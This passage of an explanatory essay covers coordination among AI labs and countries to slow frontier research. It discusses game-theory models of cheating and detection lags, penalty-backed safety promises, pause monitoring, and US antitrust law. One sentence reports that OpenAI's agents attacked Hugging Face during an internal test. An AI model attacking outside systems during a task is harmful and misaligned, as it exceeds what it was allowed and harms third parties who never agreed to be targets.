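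That would still be a worthwhile reduction, about as large as the one from a single lab cutting research to 10 percent. The auditors could also help with a later agreement on speed, since they would already be inside the labs. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, so a lab may not learn from them whether its rivals are holding back.

Adding a promise about speed wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose Gan's three labs agreed to keep research at 0.06 percent, and one of them secretly used 5 percent. By Gan's formulas, the cheating lab would finish in about 33 months instead of 69 and have an 88 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would rise by about 70 percent, while the other two labs' would roughly halve. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 6 to 19 percent.

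### How long can a lab cheat unnoticed?

Those figures assume that nobody catches a lab that cheats. If the other labs can catch it and respond, it gains less by cheating, but how much less depends on whether it keeps what it gained before they caught it.

If a fisherman who has agreed to put in 2 units cheats, he does best by putting in 4, which earns him 16 that season instead of 12. If the others notice after one season and go back to 3 units each, he earns 9 from then on. He gains 4 once and loses 3 every season afterwards, so he would have to be very impatient to cheat. His extra fishing gives him no advantage in later seasons.

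A lab that cheats on an agreement to slow down keeps its better model after its rivals find out. Fudenberg and Koh study this with two firms that have agreed to advance only as fast as safety work does. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, which happens after a fixed lag. If one firm sees that the other has cheated, it races from then on, but this doesn't remove the lead the other firm gained before it was caught.

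In the earlier example of their model, safety work moves at half of full speed, so a firm that cheats for six months before anyone notices gets three months of full-speed progress ahead. If firms also discount future profits by 20 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

| Danger beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
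| 6% a year | 5 months |
| 10% a year | 2.4 years |
| 15% a year | 5.9 years |
| 20% a year or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Detecting cheating quickly matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make slowing down worthwhile. When the danger is very large, a firm has little reason to cheat even if nobody is watching.

Quick detection also matters more when the rivalry is more positional. Suppose the danger is 10 percent a year, and a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by 60 percent a year instead of 30, while progress that both make together is worth the same as before. The longest detection lag under which both firms will keep to the slower pace then falls from 2.4 years to about one. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profit, the same danwould keep both firms to that pace however long the lag. An agreement between close competitors therefore needs something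 nearer to continuous monitoring, while occasional inspections may be enough when the hazard is purely shared.

This is the main argument for Amodei's first step. An evaluator who works inside a lab can report a faster model months before customers see it, which shortens the lag. Fudenberg and Koh make the same point. Their model assumes that a hidden AI system poses no danger until its maker deploys it, so it leaves out another reason for inspection. AI systems can be dangerous before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

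Countries that agree to a pause face a related problem, which gets worse the longer the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement to pause frontier AI while both countries' compute keeps growing. The more compute a country has, the sooner a secret project can get past the frozen frontier. If research speed doubles each year, as in Gan's model of the labs, an advance that would take 12 months at the start of a pause would take roughly six after one year and three after two. Inspectors who need four months to detect a breach and respond would be fast enough at first but too slow by the end of the second year.

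Gan finds that two countries can sustain an agreement to slow down if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting large data centres, but as secret projects became quicker, monitors would have to check what the chips are doing as well as count data centres. One result is that the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower catches up partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. This makes a pause easier for the leader to accept.

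### Promises with penalties

Racing again is a poor way to punish a lab for breaking an agreement, because it also hurts the lab doing the punishing. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study penalties that fall mainly on the lab that cheats. They use the two-player race from *To regulate or not*. In that race, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development but can end in a setback, and developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

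With a 60 percent chance of a setback, two safe developers each earn about 51 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn about 31. If only one is unsafe, it earns 61 and the safe one earns less than 1. As a result, most developers end up unsafe when there are no penalties.

In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can promise beforehand to be safe. The promise counts only if both make it, and a penalty slows down any developer that breaks it. Either developer can refuse to promise and race openly without penalty. At a 60 percent risk, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refuses. A developer that refuses therefore never gets a safe opponent to exploit, and it earns 31 in an open race instead of the 51 it could have earned by promising.

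When the risk is low enough that fast development is better for both developers, most refuse to promise safe development, so they face no penalty for racing. A rule that punished all unsafe development would slow them for no good reason. Voluntary promises therefore suit a regulator who doesn't know how dangerous the technology is.

Punishing a cheat must not slow the punisher too much. In one version of the model, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. In another, the punisher's speed falls to zero, the cheat still wins, and some developers keep making promises they break. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

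Letting labs refuse to promise is harder to defend for frontier AI than in this model, where a setback ruins only the developer who took the risk. If a catastrophe would hit everyone, a lab that openly refuses still endangers all the labs that promised. Refusal is also more tempting when there are many labs, because the others may be unwilling to abandon their agreement over one outsider. Voluntary promises could work for rules about a lab's own reliability, such as how it tests products, but a shared hazard needs a rule that also covers labs that would rather not join.

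Han and colleagues suggest that developers could enforce their promises through ordinary contracts. But competitors who sign a contract to hold back their products and punish violators may be breaking the law.

### Is it legal to slow down together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman backed Amodei's call, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under it. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need a narrow government waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

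The consumers claim that slower improvement may harm people who pay for AI, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order.

The fishery example shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Its formula, x(12 − X), also describes three companies selling the same product, if 12 − X is the profit on each unit and falls as they sell more. An agreement to cut total output from 9 to 6 raises the companies' joint profit from 27 to 36, as it does for the fishermen, but it costs their customers 22.5, mostly through higher prices. Because joint profit rises by the same amount whether an agreement saves fish or overcharges customers, a court has to ask who bears the loss.

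An agreement to limit purely positional spending does not hurt customers, because they got nothing from the spending. American courts have heard this argument. In 1991 the Justice Department sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The universities said that bidding for the best students would use up money meant for poor ones. MIT fought the case, and in 1993 an appeals court told the lower court to examine that defence more fully. Congress later allowed some of these agreements among colleges that admitted students without considering their finances. In 2022 former students sued a group of universities, alleging that they had used this exemption to overcharge students.

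AI labs would have more trouble with this defence, because their research also improves products that people buy. They would have to justify slowing down on safety grounds, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court ruled that an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

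Labs probably face less antitrust risk in agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour than in agreeing on when to train the next one. Courts usually judge joint safety standards under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this approach to qualifying research ventures and standards work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

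For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of legal experts whether labs that slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a Justice Department business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department would challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another thought that existing law might not allow safety benefits to offset a loss of competition at all, which would limit what such a letter could promise.

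A letter or waiver could allow labs to agree on limits to capability research while banning any agreement on prices or on how much service to sell. Gan suggests a similar distinction and points out that a common rule would move compute from research to serving customers. That could make existing models cheaper or more available, although Gan's model has no prices and can't show that customers would gain overall. The permission should not cover limits on safety research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and slower research there would have left the public with more pollution.

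Even a generous American waiver would not cover Europe, where labs also sell their models and where, Constantin points out, they have nobody to ask for one. A law that limits every lab would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be obeying a government instead of an agreement among themselves. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law, even if they would profit from it.
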